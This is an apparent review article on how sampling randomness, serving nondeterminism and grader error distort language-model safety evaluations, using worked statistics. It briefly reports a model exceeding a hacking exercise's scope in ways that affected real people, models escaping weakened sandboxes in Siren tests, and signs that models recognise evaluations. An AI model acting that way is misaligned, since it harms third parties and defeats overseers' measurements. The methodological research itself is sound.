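# Sampling variance as a confound when language models serve as research instruments

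## Language models as interviewers, simulated users and graders

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something testers worry about, such as flattering a user or opening files without permission. A script can check answers to short factual questions against a key, but long conversations have no answer key and people read transcripts slowly, so researchers give much of the work to other language models. One model talks to the model being tested, another reads the transcript and scores it, and a program averages the scores into a rate.

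Social scientists also use language models in their research. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to assign a number or category to a social concept. Those papers contained 50 such tasks, and in 47 of them the model labelled or coded data. Desai et al. call a model used this way a measurement instrument, and the term suits safety research too. Here, an *instrument* is any model that produces or scores the data, and the *target model* is the one whose behaviour the researchers want to measure.

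Language models used as research instruments differ mainly in how much they have to invent. A *simulated user* plays the human side of a test conversation. An *auditor* invents more. It starts from a short written brief, the scenario instruction, then makes up a situation, plays it out with the target model and tries to elicit a given behaviour. An *interviewer* does a more limited version of this job, asking the target questions and following up on its answers. A *grader* scores or classifies another model's output, which much of the literature calls "LLM-as-a-judge". A researcher can use one model in several of these roles, or have the target grade itself.

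Language models used as interviewers, simulated users or graders sample their outputs, so the same request can produce a different question, conversation or verdict. A reader who sees only the final rates may mistake that variation for a difference between the models under test.

### Where the random choices fall

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one using those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains that low temperatures exaggerate the differences between the probabilities, so the most likely token is nearly always drawn. High temperatures shrink those differences, giving unlikely tokens more of a chance. The *seed*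 is the number that starts the random number generator behind the draws. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software would reproduce the same text, but the probabilities can shift slightly with the hardware and the load on the server, so even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output.

A reply of 500 tokens is therefore 500 draws, each depending on the ones before it. One different word in the first line can change the rest of the reply.

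A *run* is one complete execution of a measurement, from first message to final score. Suppose a researcher instructs an auditor to test whether the target, an accounting assistant that discovers inflated sales figures, conceals them when a colleague asks. The auditor makes the first random choice of the run when it writes the opening message. It must choose how large the fraud is, who committed it and how friendly the colleague sounds, and these details determine how hard the test is.

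The target's reply is the second random choice, and it is an awkward one because its variation is partly a property of the model under study. A model that conceals fraud one time in ten really does have that tendency, but a single run will usually miss it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking challenge on a simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, set the model Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A tester who picked one of those 43 runs at random would have seen nothing wrong about four times in five.

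The auditor reads the reply and writes its next message, which may press harder or drop the subject. This choice is also random, and it responds to an earlier random choice. After many turns, two runs that began from the same scenario instruction can be quite different conversations.

Once the conversation is over, the grader reads the transcript, often writes out some reasoning, and gives a score. Both the reasoning and the score are further draws. Ordinary code then extracts the number from the grader's text, compares it with a threshold and takes an average. This code always gives the same result from the same verdicts, although a careless rule can reintroduce randomness. Desai and colleagues mention one paper in which the model was resampled until it produced a number.

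Published pipelines can have more steps than this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. An investigator with tools for inspecting the target's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reports the share that score 6 or higher. A transcript near the threshold counts or doesn't, depending on whether the judge happens to give it a 5 or a 6.

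An evaluation called Siren suggests how much an auditor's wording could affect results. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model gets a routine task inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The researchers have weakened the sandbox on purpose and left something useful outside it. Siren's scenarios are fixed, so every model gets the same text, and Anthropic could measure the effect of changing it. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic also removed lines that gave the model broad authority over the computer it was working on and lines that asked for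 a thorough search and an account of it, and the rate fell by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. The newest models differed from one another by only 11 points, from 21% to 32%. An auditor that improvised such scenarios would presumably include a line about broad authority in some runs and not in others, which could affect the measured rate more than the choice of target model does.

### Random error, bias and confounds

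A measurement's error consists of *random error*, which averages out over repetitions, and *bias*, which does not. If a grader gives one transcript a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday, the researcher can call it fifty times and take the mean. If the grader adds a point to every long answer, averaging fifty calls gives a more precise estimate of a score that is still a point too high.

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result and *valid* if it measures what it claims to. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer. One that always shows two degrees too many is reliable but wrong, while one that fluctuates at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense. The chapter also describes a ranking of ten language models in which the top two swap places when a colleague repeats the evaluation the next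 day. Neither model has changed, but the colleague used a slightly different prompt template, a different seed and a different subset of annotators.

Reliability is easier to check than validity because rerunning the study tests it directly, whereas validity requires an argument about meaning. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named the concept they were measuring with a single word or short phrase and never defined it. In one prompt, researchers asked whether a post was offensive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model could answer with perfect consistency while using a notion of offensiveness that the researchers would reject.

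Siren has the same difficulty in a milder form. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, lists the behaviours that Anthropic counts separately: trying to get outside the sandbox, using what is outside it, and doing so without any reasonable authorisation. The newest models did at least the first in 21% to 32% of scenarios and the last in 0.6% to 1.6%. Both rates may be repeatable, but more runs will not help decide which one to call the "escape" rate.

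The usual definition of *confound* does not cover random error. In causal inference, a confounder influences both which condition a case falls under and how the case turns out. Age confounds a comparison of two drugs if doctors give one of them mostly to older patients, who recover more slowly whatever they take. The random draws inside a simulated user have no influence on whether the researcher is testing model A or model B. Over many repetitions of the study, the draws favour neither model, and the average difference is correct. Statisticians would call this kind of error noise, and it makes a result imprecise.

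Noise does act as a confound when a study ties a single draw of the instrument to each condition. Say an auditor writes one scenario for A and another for B, and the researcher then holds a hundred conversations with each model on its own scenario. By chance B's scenario is the more tempting. The gap between the two observed rates is then

$$\text{observed gap} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (d_A - d_B) + \text{remaining noise}$$

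where μ is a model's true rate over all the scenarios the auditor might have written, and d is the amount by which the one scenario it did write pushes that rate up or down. A hundred more conversations will shrink the remaining noise. They leave d untouched, because every conversation with A uses A's scenario. If the researcher could repeat the whole study with fresh scenarios, the d terms would cancel on average, but in the one study that exists they are a fixed quantity, and nothing in the data separates it from the difference between the models. People who design experiments use "confounded" in just this sense, for two effects that the data cannot tell apart.

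The instrument can also behave differently under each condition. A simulated user, for example, reacts to what it reads. If model A writes long, warm replies, the simulated user may become more agreeable and stop challenging it, which gives A an easier test than model B. The average error then differs between the two models, so repeating the study reproduces the false gap. Epidemiologists call this differential measurement error, and it is a bias even though every step that produces it is a random draw.

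The simulated user's softening contaminates the measurement if a researcher wants to know how A behaves under a fixed amount of pressure. But a researcher who wants to know how often A's conversations with people end badly might reasonably treat the softening as part of A's effect, provided that real people soften in the same way.

Here, a confound is anything other than the behaviour under study that differs between conditions in the data and changes the scores. Random error counts as a confound only when the study's design, or the instrument's reaction to the target, makes it differ between conditions.

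### How large the published gaps are

Whether sampling variance matters for a finding depends first on the size of the gap. The tests Anthropic reported around its November 2026 releases show gaps of almost every size.

One of these tests, separate from Siren, counted how often models used material from outside a sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Faisal says the test had more than 1,800 scenarios but doesn't give the number of runs per scenario. The primary document for the release is the Mythos 5.2 system card, which covers sandbox escapes in section 6.5.1, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

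With 1,800 scenarios, the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios. If each scenario gave one independent result, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two rates this low by about 0.6 points (the standard error). So this gap is no reason to rank one model above the other. Sonnet 5.5's rate is 2 points above Mythos 5.2's, or about three standard errors. That difference is probably real, unless many of the scenarios are near copies of each other and so amount to fewer independent tests.

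The 36-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is much larger, at nearly thirty standard errors. Scoring error could explain it only if the procedure misread about a third of the scenarios for one model and hardly any for the other. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the improvement in its headline, which is a fair description of the change since Mythos 5 but would have been meaningless as a comparison with Opus 5.5.

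Moderate gaps are harder to judge. The system card measures evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model internally treats the situation as a test and that this affects its behavior. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, which cheema compares with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. With 200 transcripts per model, the standard error of the 7-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,300 per model, the standard error would be about 1.4 points.

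*Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports an automated audit of that model at the larger size, with 2,300 investigation sessions. These covered about 1,150 scenarios, with roughly two sessions per scenario. Two sessions on the same scenario share its peculiarities, so 2,300 sessions can carry less information than 2,300 separate scenarios would. All of these standard errors also leave out any bias in the judge, which would be the same size at 200 transcripts as at 2,300.

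### Two models and fifty scenarios

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two target models, A and B, is more *sycophantic*, that is, more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The researcher writes instructions for 50 scenarios. In one, a user shows the target a savings plan with an arithmetic mistake and gets annoyed at any correction. In another, the user has written a weak short story and hopes to hear that it is ready for a publisher.

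A simulated user plays each scenario once with A and once with B, which makes 100 conversations. A grader reads each transcript once and records whether the target gave way, yes or no. Each model's score is its share of yes verdicts, so one changed verdict moves the score by 2 percentage points.

A and B meet the same 50 scenarios, the same simulated user and the same grader, so neither gets harder instructions or a stricter judge by chance. But their conversations still differ. In the savings scenario, random token sampling may lead the simulated user to object three times to A's correction and only once to B's. The grader may then fail a borderline transcript that it would have passed on a second reading. With one conversation and one verdict for each model in each scenario, the researcher cannot tell whether A always gives way in a scenario or just happened to that time.

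## Why the same request can give different answers

*Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four causes of variation between replies to the same request: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, unannounced model updates, and *expert routing*, in which some models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate sampling but not the other three causes.

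### Deliberate sampling

A model's first output at each step is a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*. The software turns logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits affect the result, and dividing by a small *T* widens them.

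Suppose a grader's next token will almost certainly be "yes" or "no", and the logit for "yes" is 1.1 higher. At *T* = 1 the odds are $e^{1.1}$, or about 3 to 1, so "yes" has a probability of 75%. Dividing by *T* = 0.5 doubles the gap to 2.2, which raises the odds to about 9 to 1 and the probability of "yes" to 90%. At *T* = 0.1 the gap is 11, and "no" turns up about once in 60,000 calls. *T* = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the formula and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called *greedy decoding*. The logits are the same in all of these cases, so the more consistent answers at low *T* don't mean the model is more confident in "yes".

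A seed determines the random numbers used in the next step, the draw. The software takes a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below 0.75 and "no" otherwise. If the first number for a given seed is 0.81, the verdict will be "no" on every run with that seed, even though the model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no". A hundred reruns with that seed repeat a single observation, so estimating the 75 to 25 split takes many different seeds.

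*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, shows that results from a single seed can mislead. Qwen3.5-9B complied with injected instructions 57% of the time under one seed, but 46% and 47% under two others. The benchmark's main success rate, which is based on more cases, varied by only about a point. Whether a target model refuses a harmful request can also depend on the seed.

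Using the same seed for two target models does not make chance affect them in the same way, because once their replies differ by a word, the same random numbers determine different choices.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

Even with a fixed seed, a busy server may not repeat the same draw. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. In another demonstration, a short program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

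Each logit is computed from many such sums. The operations that produce a model's next token almost never depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that it is mostly wrong to attribute the varying output to parallel cores adding their numbers in whatever order they finish, as a popular explanation does.

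The order of the additions depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The arithmetic runs in small GPU programs called *kernels*, which are written for speed. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the subtotals, which rounds differently. The logits for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. The server would compute the same numbers if it received exactly the same batch again, but a researcher controls only one request in the batch.

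These rounding differences are tiny, and the most probable token usually stays the same. But when two tokens have almost the same probability, a slight change can reverse their order, as Messina and Scotta (2026) point out in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*. The model then picks a different token and generates the rest of its answer from there.

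Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different 1,000-token answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a score produces many tokens in which its answers can diverge like this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change the accuracy of reasoning models.

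The remedy is a *batch-invariant kernel*, which adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. One way to do this is to cut long sums into pieces of a fixed size. A fast kernel might cut 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250, then use a different number of pieces when the load changes. A batch-invariant one always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. A smaller job that took 26 seconds on the standard server took 55 with the first version and 42 after some improvement. SGLang, another widely used program for serving models, has since adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

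*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tests the cause more cleanly. It has language models judge whether a device's documents satisfy a requirement. Suzuki's company has built a deterministic pipeline for this work, so it has an interest in the result, but the design is simple. Eight concurrent senders submitted 70 prompts to one model on one server, first with batch invariance on and then with it off. With it on, all 350 outputs matched the reference byte for byte. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label (such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied") varied on 5. Batch invariance made the run 18% slower. Even with batch invariance on, 30 of 650 labels changed when the same prompts were run on a different model of GPU.

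Messina and Scotta propose measuring this residual noise as a *background temperature*, the temperature at which a system without the noise would vary as much as the real one does at temperature 0. To estimate it, they send the same questions repeatedly to the real system at temperature 0, measure how often the answers match, and look for the temperature at which a stable reference model's answers match equally often. The estimate is rough when the reference is a different model, because a model with more near-ties will vary more under the same rounding noise.

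Serving noise matters most to a researcher who expects exact repetition. At temperature 1, rounding might move the probability of "yes" from 75% to 75.01%, which would change about one draw in 10,000. Sampling, by comparison, would produce "no" on about a quarter of calls.

### What a model name leaves open

A model's output also depends on the system that runs it. Anthropic tells developers that the weights behind a model ID are fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally producing minor differences in behaviour.

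The company that runs the hardware can also affect the answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports an accidental test of this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, used as a grader. One measurement needed a feature that the usual host did not offer, so it ran on another host, with the same prompts and greedy decoding. The two hosts returned different verdicts on 22% of 279 cases. The grader's rate of one particular error was 48% on one host and 39% on the other. That difference could be chance, but it is larger than several gaps between models that the paper treats as worth reporting.

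Suzuki compared seven commercial models through two routes each and found a clear difference between routes for one of them. At temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying text on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its label changed between the first day and the second on one or two prompts, depending on the route. Repeated runs on a single day would have missed this change.

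Some settings in a request may have no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model no longer supports temperature or two related sampling settings. Requests that include them still succeed, but the service silently ignores the settings, so a methods section could report "temperature 0" in good faith and be wrong. An ignored setting can also start to take effect. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one way of setting how much effort recent Claude models put into reasoning. On that day it began passing the setting on, so the requests reaching the model changed even when nobody had edited the script that sent them.

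Suzuki measured fourteen commercial deployments (a deployment is a model reached through a particular route) in October 2026. Eight rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Only the other two, both Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature 0. Over five runs in one day, the label changed at least once on 0 to 18 of the 70 prompts, depending on the deployment. When asked whether a study had used at least two glucose meters with ten measurements at each glucose level, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Five runs without a change don't prove that a deployment is stable, since a label that changes on 45% of calls still has about a 5% chance of staying the same across all five.

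When Suzuki reduced the models' reasoning, more labels changed in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the number of prompts whose labels changed rose from 14 to 42. Long reasoning gives early differences more room to grow, but it may also lead runs that start differently to the same verdict.

### The Zhu and Zhang audit

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to hold a grader to the standards of a laboratory instrument. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a model can tell, from part of a written solution, whether the final answer will be right. They *preregistered* the study, which meant writing down how repeatable the grader had to be before they collected the data, and they did not allow themselves to relax the thresholds afterwards. The grader failed to meet the thresholds in both of their campaigns,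 so they never tested the original question.

In the first campaign, the grader judged partial solutions to arithmetic problems, with four candidates per problem. Zhu and Zhang read the probability of "correct" directly from the model's output at temperature 0 instead of sampling a verdict, and ranked the four candidates by that probability. They repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and compared the original and repeated rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed one. They required a median correlation of at least 0.90 and got 0.400.

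The median change in the probabilities was 0.0067, well inside the permitted 0.03. But in about 84% of the problems the four candidates were all right or all wrong, and the grader gave them nearly equal probabilities. The smallest gap between neighbouring candidates was typically around $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so shifts of a few thousandths were more than enough to change their order. More calls would not have fixed the ranking. In a simulation with up to 748,000 calls, none of 500 attempts reached the threshold, because averaging reduces noise but does not separate tied candidates.

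For the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang had the grader rank ten candidates in a single reply. At least 24 hours later, they resent 100 of these requests, byte for byte, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did.

The passage of a day did not explain the difference, although Zhu and Zhang at first called the effect "overnight drift". They then sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two rounds from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5% of the rankings, and two rounds from different days agreed on 80.0%. The original 78% was within the range they saw in a single day. A second series over five days gave nearly the same figures, although one day was noticeably less stable than the others and nothing in the records had distinguished it beforehand.

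Changing provider did not solve the problem. Median same-day agreement was 74% for a model from Mistral, 78% for one from Qwen, 85% for one from OpenAI and 88% for one from DeepSeek. Some providers return a code with each reply to identify the system configuration. DeepSeek's answers varied even though its code stayed the same throughout.

Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. Pairs of runs disagreed on 1.28% of the rankings when the server was quiet and on 10.75%, or 8.4 times as many, when eight streams of other requests ran in the background. Those figures exclude malformed replies. Under the stricter rule that Zhu and Zhang had fixed in advance, which counts a malformed ranking as a disagreement, the rates were 7.2% and 17%, a ratio of about 2.4. Load clearly matters under both rules, but the size of the increase depends a good deal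 on whether malformed replies are excluded.

It is odd that load affected the outputs, since batch-invariant kernels are designed to prevent that. Suzuki found one way it can happen. A server reads long prompts in chunks. When several prompts together exceed a shared chunk limit, where the server splits each one depends on which others are waiting. With a lower limit and eight requests at a time, about 15% of outputs changed in Suzuki's otherwise deterministic system. Nobody has shown that this happened on Zhu and Zhang's server.

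These failures may not fully carry over to ordinary grading, because ranking ten nearly identical candidates is close to the hardest task for a noisy instrument. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and one swapped pair makes the whole ranking count as a mismatch. In the next-day test, 98.6% of the pairs kept their order, the top choice was the same in 95% of the rankings, and 78% of the rankings matched completely. If pairs flipped independently, 98.6% agreement per pair would leave only a little over half of the rankings intact. The actual share is higher because the flips cluster. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of tasks produced the near-ties.

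When candidates were built with known mistakes, so that there was a real difference to find, the comparison of the correct candidate with a wrong one varied across four passes for only 19 of 765 pairs. Those passes were minutes apart, so the figure is not directly comparable with the rankings, but it fits the explanation that answers vary more when candidates are nearly tied. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports another case far from a near tie. A model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls.

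The audit therefore does not give an error rate for a grader that answers yes or no about a transcript, but it shows that repeatability depends on how close the cases are to a tie. A transcript near a scoring threshold is a near-tie, like a pair of Zhu and Zhang's candidates, and a safety evaluation may contain many such transcripts or very few.

### What temperature 0 buys

Where the setting works, temperature 0 removes most of the variation between reruns and makes a pipeline easier to debug, though a grader can still give conflicting verdicts on the same input. Suzuki makes a stronger argument for fully identical output, which is that if nothing varies by itself, any difference after a change of document or model must come from that change.

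But a consistent verdict can still be uncertain. At temperature 0, a grader that gives "yes" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both answer "yes" every time. The logits still show the difference, but the researcher no longer sees it, and a trivial change to the prompt may change the first grader's answer to "no".

Temperature 0 can also distort a rate. Suppose one model gives in to the user 60% of the time in each of 50 scenarios, and another does so 40% of the time. If a single token determines whether a model gives in, then at temperature 0 the first model gives in in all 50 scenarios and the second in none, so a difference of 20 percentage points becomes one of 100. Similarly, a model that conceals fraud one time in ten at temperature 1 may never do so at temperature 0, so a test at temperature 0 could miss behaviour that customers encounter at temperature 1.

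When a grader reasons before it scores, greedy decoding (temperature 0) may not produce the verdict that the grader reaches most often under sampling. Suppose the most likely opening sentence has a probability of 40% and always leads to "fail", while several other openings share the remaining 60% and all lead to "pass". The grader would then pass the transcript in about 60% of repeated samples but fail it at temperature 0.

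Always choosing the likeliest token has a further drawback for a simulated user, because it tends to produce generic and repetitive text, as *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains. A simulated user at temperature 0 would also press each point in only one way, unlike real users.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that replications aim for a similar distribution of results rather than the same output. Researchers would run the task several times and report the spread, which a single run at temperature 0 cannot provide. A replication would succeed if its result fell within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean.

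## How random variation becomes a false finding

A noisy instrument will nearly always give two identical models different scores. This does no harm if the researcher knows how large such differences tend to be. Random variation becomes a false finding in five main ways. In two of them the researcher underestimates the noise, in two the noise shifts the scores, and in the fifth the researcher reports the luckiest of several results.

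### One run per model

In the study with two models and fifty sycophancy scenarios, suppose 41 scenarios come out the same way every time, and in each of the other nine the target gives in on half of all runs. The number of those nine scenarios in which it gives in then has a standard deviation across runs of $\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$, or 3 percentage points of the score.

The difference between two such scores varies more than either score alone, because the variances add. For two single runs, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}$, or 4.2 points. If A scores 24% and B scores 30%, the gap is only 1.4 standard deviations. Two models with identical tendencies would differ by at least 6 points in about 16% of such studies. With four runs per model, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 2.1 points, and the same gap would be much better evidence of a real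 difference.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of variation on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks scored by automated tests, so no grader adds noise. They ran twelve setups ten times each. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With this much variation, a 2-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that a new model is better than the old one. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement would take nine runs per model. A 1-point improvement would take 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

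Most safety tests have far fewer than 500 items. With the same mix of stable and unstable tasks, scores on a 50-item test would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points.

### Counting one conversation thirty times

Some studies have many scores but few independent ones. Suppose a researcher collects 20 conversations and has the grader score all 30 of the target's turns in each, for a total of 600 scores. A target that gives way early tends to keep giving way, so scores from the same conversation resemble each other. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between conversations rather than within them.

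The *design effect* is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of the average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which comes from a 1965 book by Kish on survey sampling:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (B - 1)\rho$$

Here B is the number of scores per conversation. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 600 scores are equivalent to about 62 independent ones. If the target gives way in 20% of turns, the naive standard error is 1.6 points and the correct one is 5.1.

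Longer conversations would add little, because 20 conversations with this correlation are equivalent to at most 20/0.3, or about 67, independent scores, however many turns the grader scores. Another 20 conversations would raise the effective sample size from 62 to 124.

The same thing happens when researchers give a model the same prompt many times. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. But this correction applies to comparisons between groups of prompts. Because every model answered every prompt, differences between prompts largely cancel when the four models are compared, and applying the design effect there would understate the precision of the result.

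Researchers can also estimate the dependence from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for how much scores in the same group deviate together from the average. If the scores in a group are identical, the formula treats the group as a single observation.

Few researchers who score individual turns seem to correct for dependence between turns in the same conversation. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no such correction. Schessl also tested the effect of omitting it on 202 real conversations between people and language models, looking for links between 66 measures of the text and labels for manipulative behaviour. Treating all 11,639 pairs of turns as independent produced 81 significant associations, of which 34 (42%) were no longer significant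 after the correction.

These 34 associations are unproven, but not necessarily false. In data that Schessl had set aside, 57% of the associations that survived the correction replicated, compared with 30% of the others, so the correction separated stronger findings from weaker ones, but imperfectly. The 42% depends heavily on what the researcher measures. A running total changes little from one turn to the next, so for such measures the 11,639 pairs were worth only about 435 independent observations. For a measure of how much the text changed between turns, they were worth more than 10,000. Even the correction may be too lenient, because it treats the 202 conversations as independent although only five people took part in them.

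### Random errors on a rare behaviour

Random grading errors can shift an average, because they cancel only if as many verdicts flip from no to yes as from yes to no. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all the transcripts are clean, and any wrong verdict on a clean transcript is a false alarm, so the errors tend to raise the measured rate.

Suppose the target misbehaves in 2% of 1,000 transcripts and the grader flips 5% of its verdicts at random. Of the 20 real cases, it reports 19. Of the 980 clean transcripts, it flags 49. The measured rate is therefore 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%, and almost three quarters of the flagged transcripts are clean. If *p* is the true rate and *f* the flip rate,

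$$\text{measured rate} = p(1-f) + (1-p)f = f + (1-2f)p$$

If a grader mislabels a random fraction *f* of transcripts, a model that never misbehaves will still score *f* on average, and every true difference between models is multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. With *f* at 5%, two models that misbehave in 2% and 4% of transcripts will score 6.8% and 8.6% on average. The true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.8, and the model that misbehaves twice as often looks only about a quarter worse. The gap is also harder to detect. With 1,000 transcripts per model, it would be 2.6 standard errors with a perfect grader but is only 1.5 with this one, so a study is likely to conclude wrongly that the models do not differ.

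For common behaviours the shift goes the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any better one.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with much rarer events, posts that break an online platform's rules. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags one clean post in a thousand, about half of the flagged posts are clean. When experts checked such false alarms, they typically found borderline material, so a rise in the flagged rate may still mean that something has got worse, even if the rate is not an accurate count of violations.

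Applying a threshold to scores on a scale from 1 to 10 makes random errors more damaging. Suppose a study counts transcripts that score 6 or higher, and many more transcripts merit a 5 than a 6. Random errors of one point in either direction will then raise more transcripts from 5 to 6 than they lower from 6 to 5, so the measured rate goes up.

Grading each transcript several times helps if the grader's errors are independent across readings. Taking the majority of three verdicts then cuts a 5% flip rate to 0.7%, so the true rate of 2% is measured as 2.7%. Repetition doesn't help if the grader misreads the same transcripts every time, but a researcher who knows the error rates can still correct the total arithmetically.

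### Noise that differs between models

So far the grader has been equally unreliable for both models. Suppose instead that it flips 5% of its verdicts on A and 7% on B, and that both models misbehave in 2% of transcripts. A will score 6.8% and B 8.7%, a 1.9-point gap that comes entirely from the grader.

Even a grader with no bias against B could easily be less consistent on B's transcripts than on A's. Zhu and Zhang's audit showed that a grader's answers vary most when cases are close to a tie. If B hedges more than A, more of B's transcripts will be borderline, and the same grader will flip more of its verdicts on them.

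Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for the damage. For each condition in a study, let α be the share of clean cases that the grader flags and β the share of real cases that it misses. The grader then shifts the measured rate by

$$b = \alpha(1-p) - \beta p$$

and the error in the gap is the difference between the two values of *b*. In the example, *b* is 4.8 points for A and 6.7 for B. A grader's overall accuracy does not enter the formula, so a high accuracy cannot guarantee a sound comparison.

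Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Benchmark Illusion* that an annotator with higher overall accuracy can give a worse estimate. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a bad reaction, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. An annotator that flipped 15% of its labels at random was 85% accurate and gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were about 94% accurate, but one mostly missed reactions among patients who had taken the drug and the other mostly missed them among patients who had not. Their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43, both further from 1.0 than the first annotator's.

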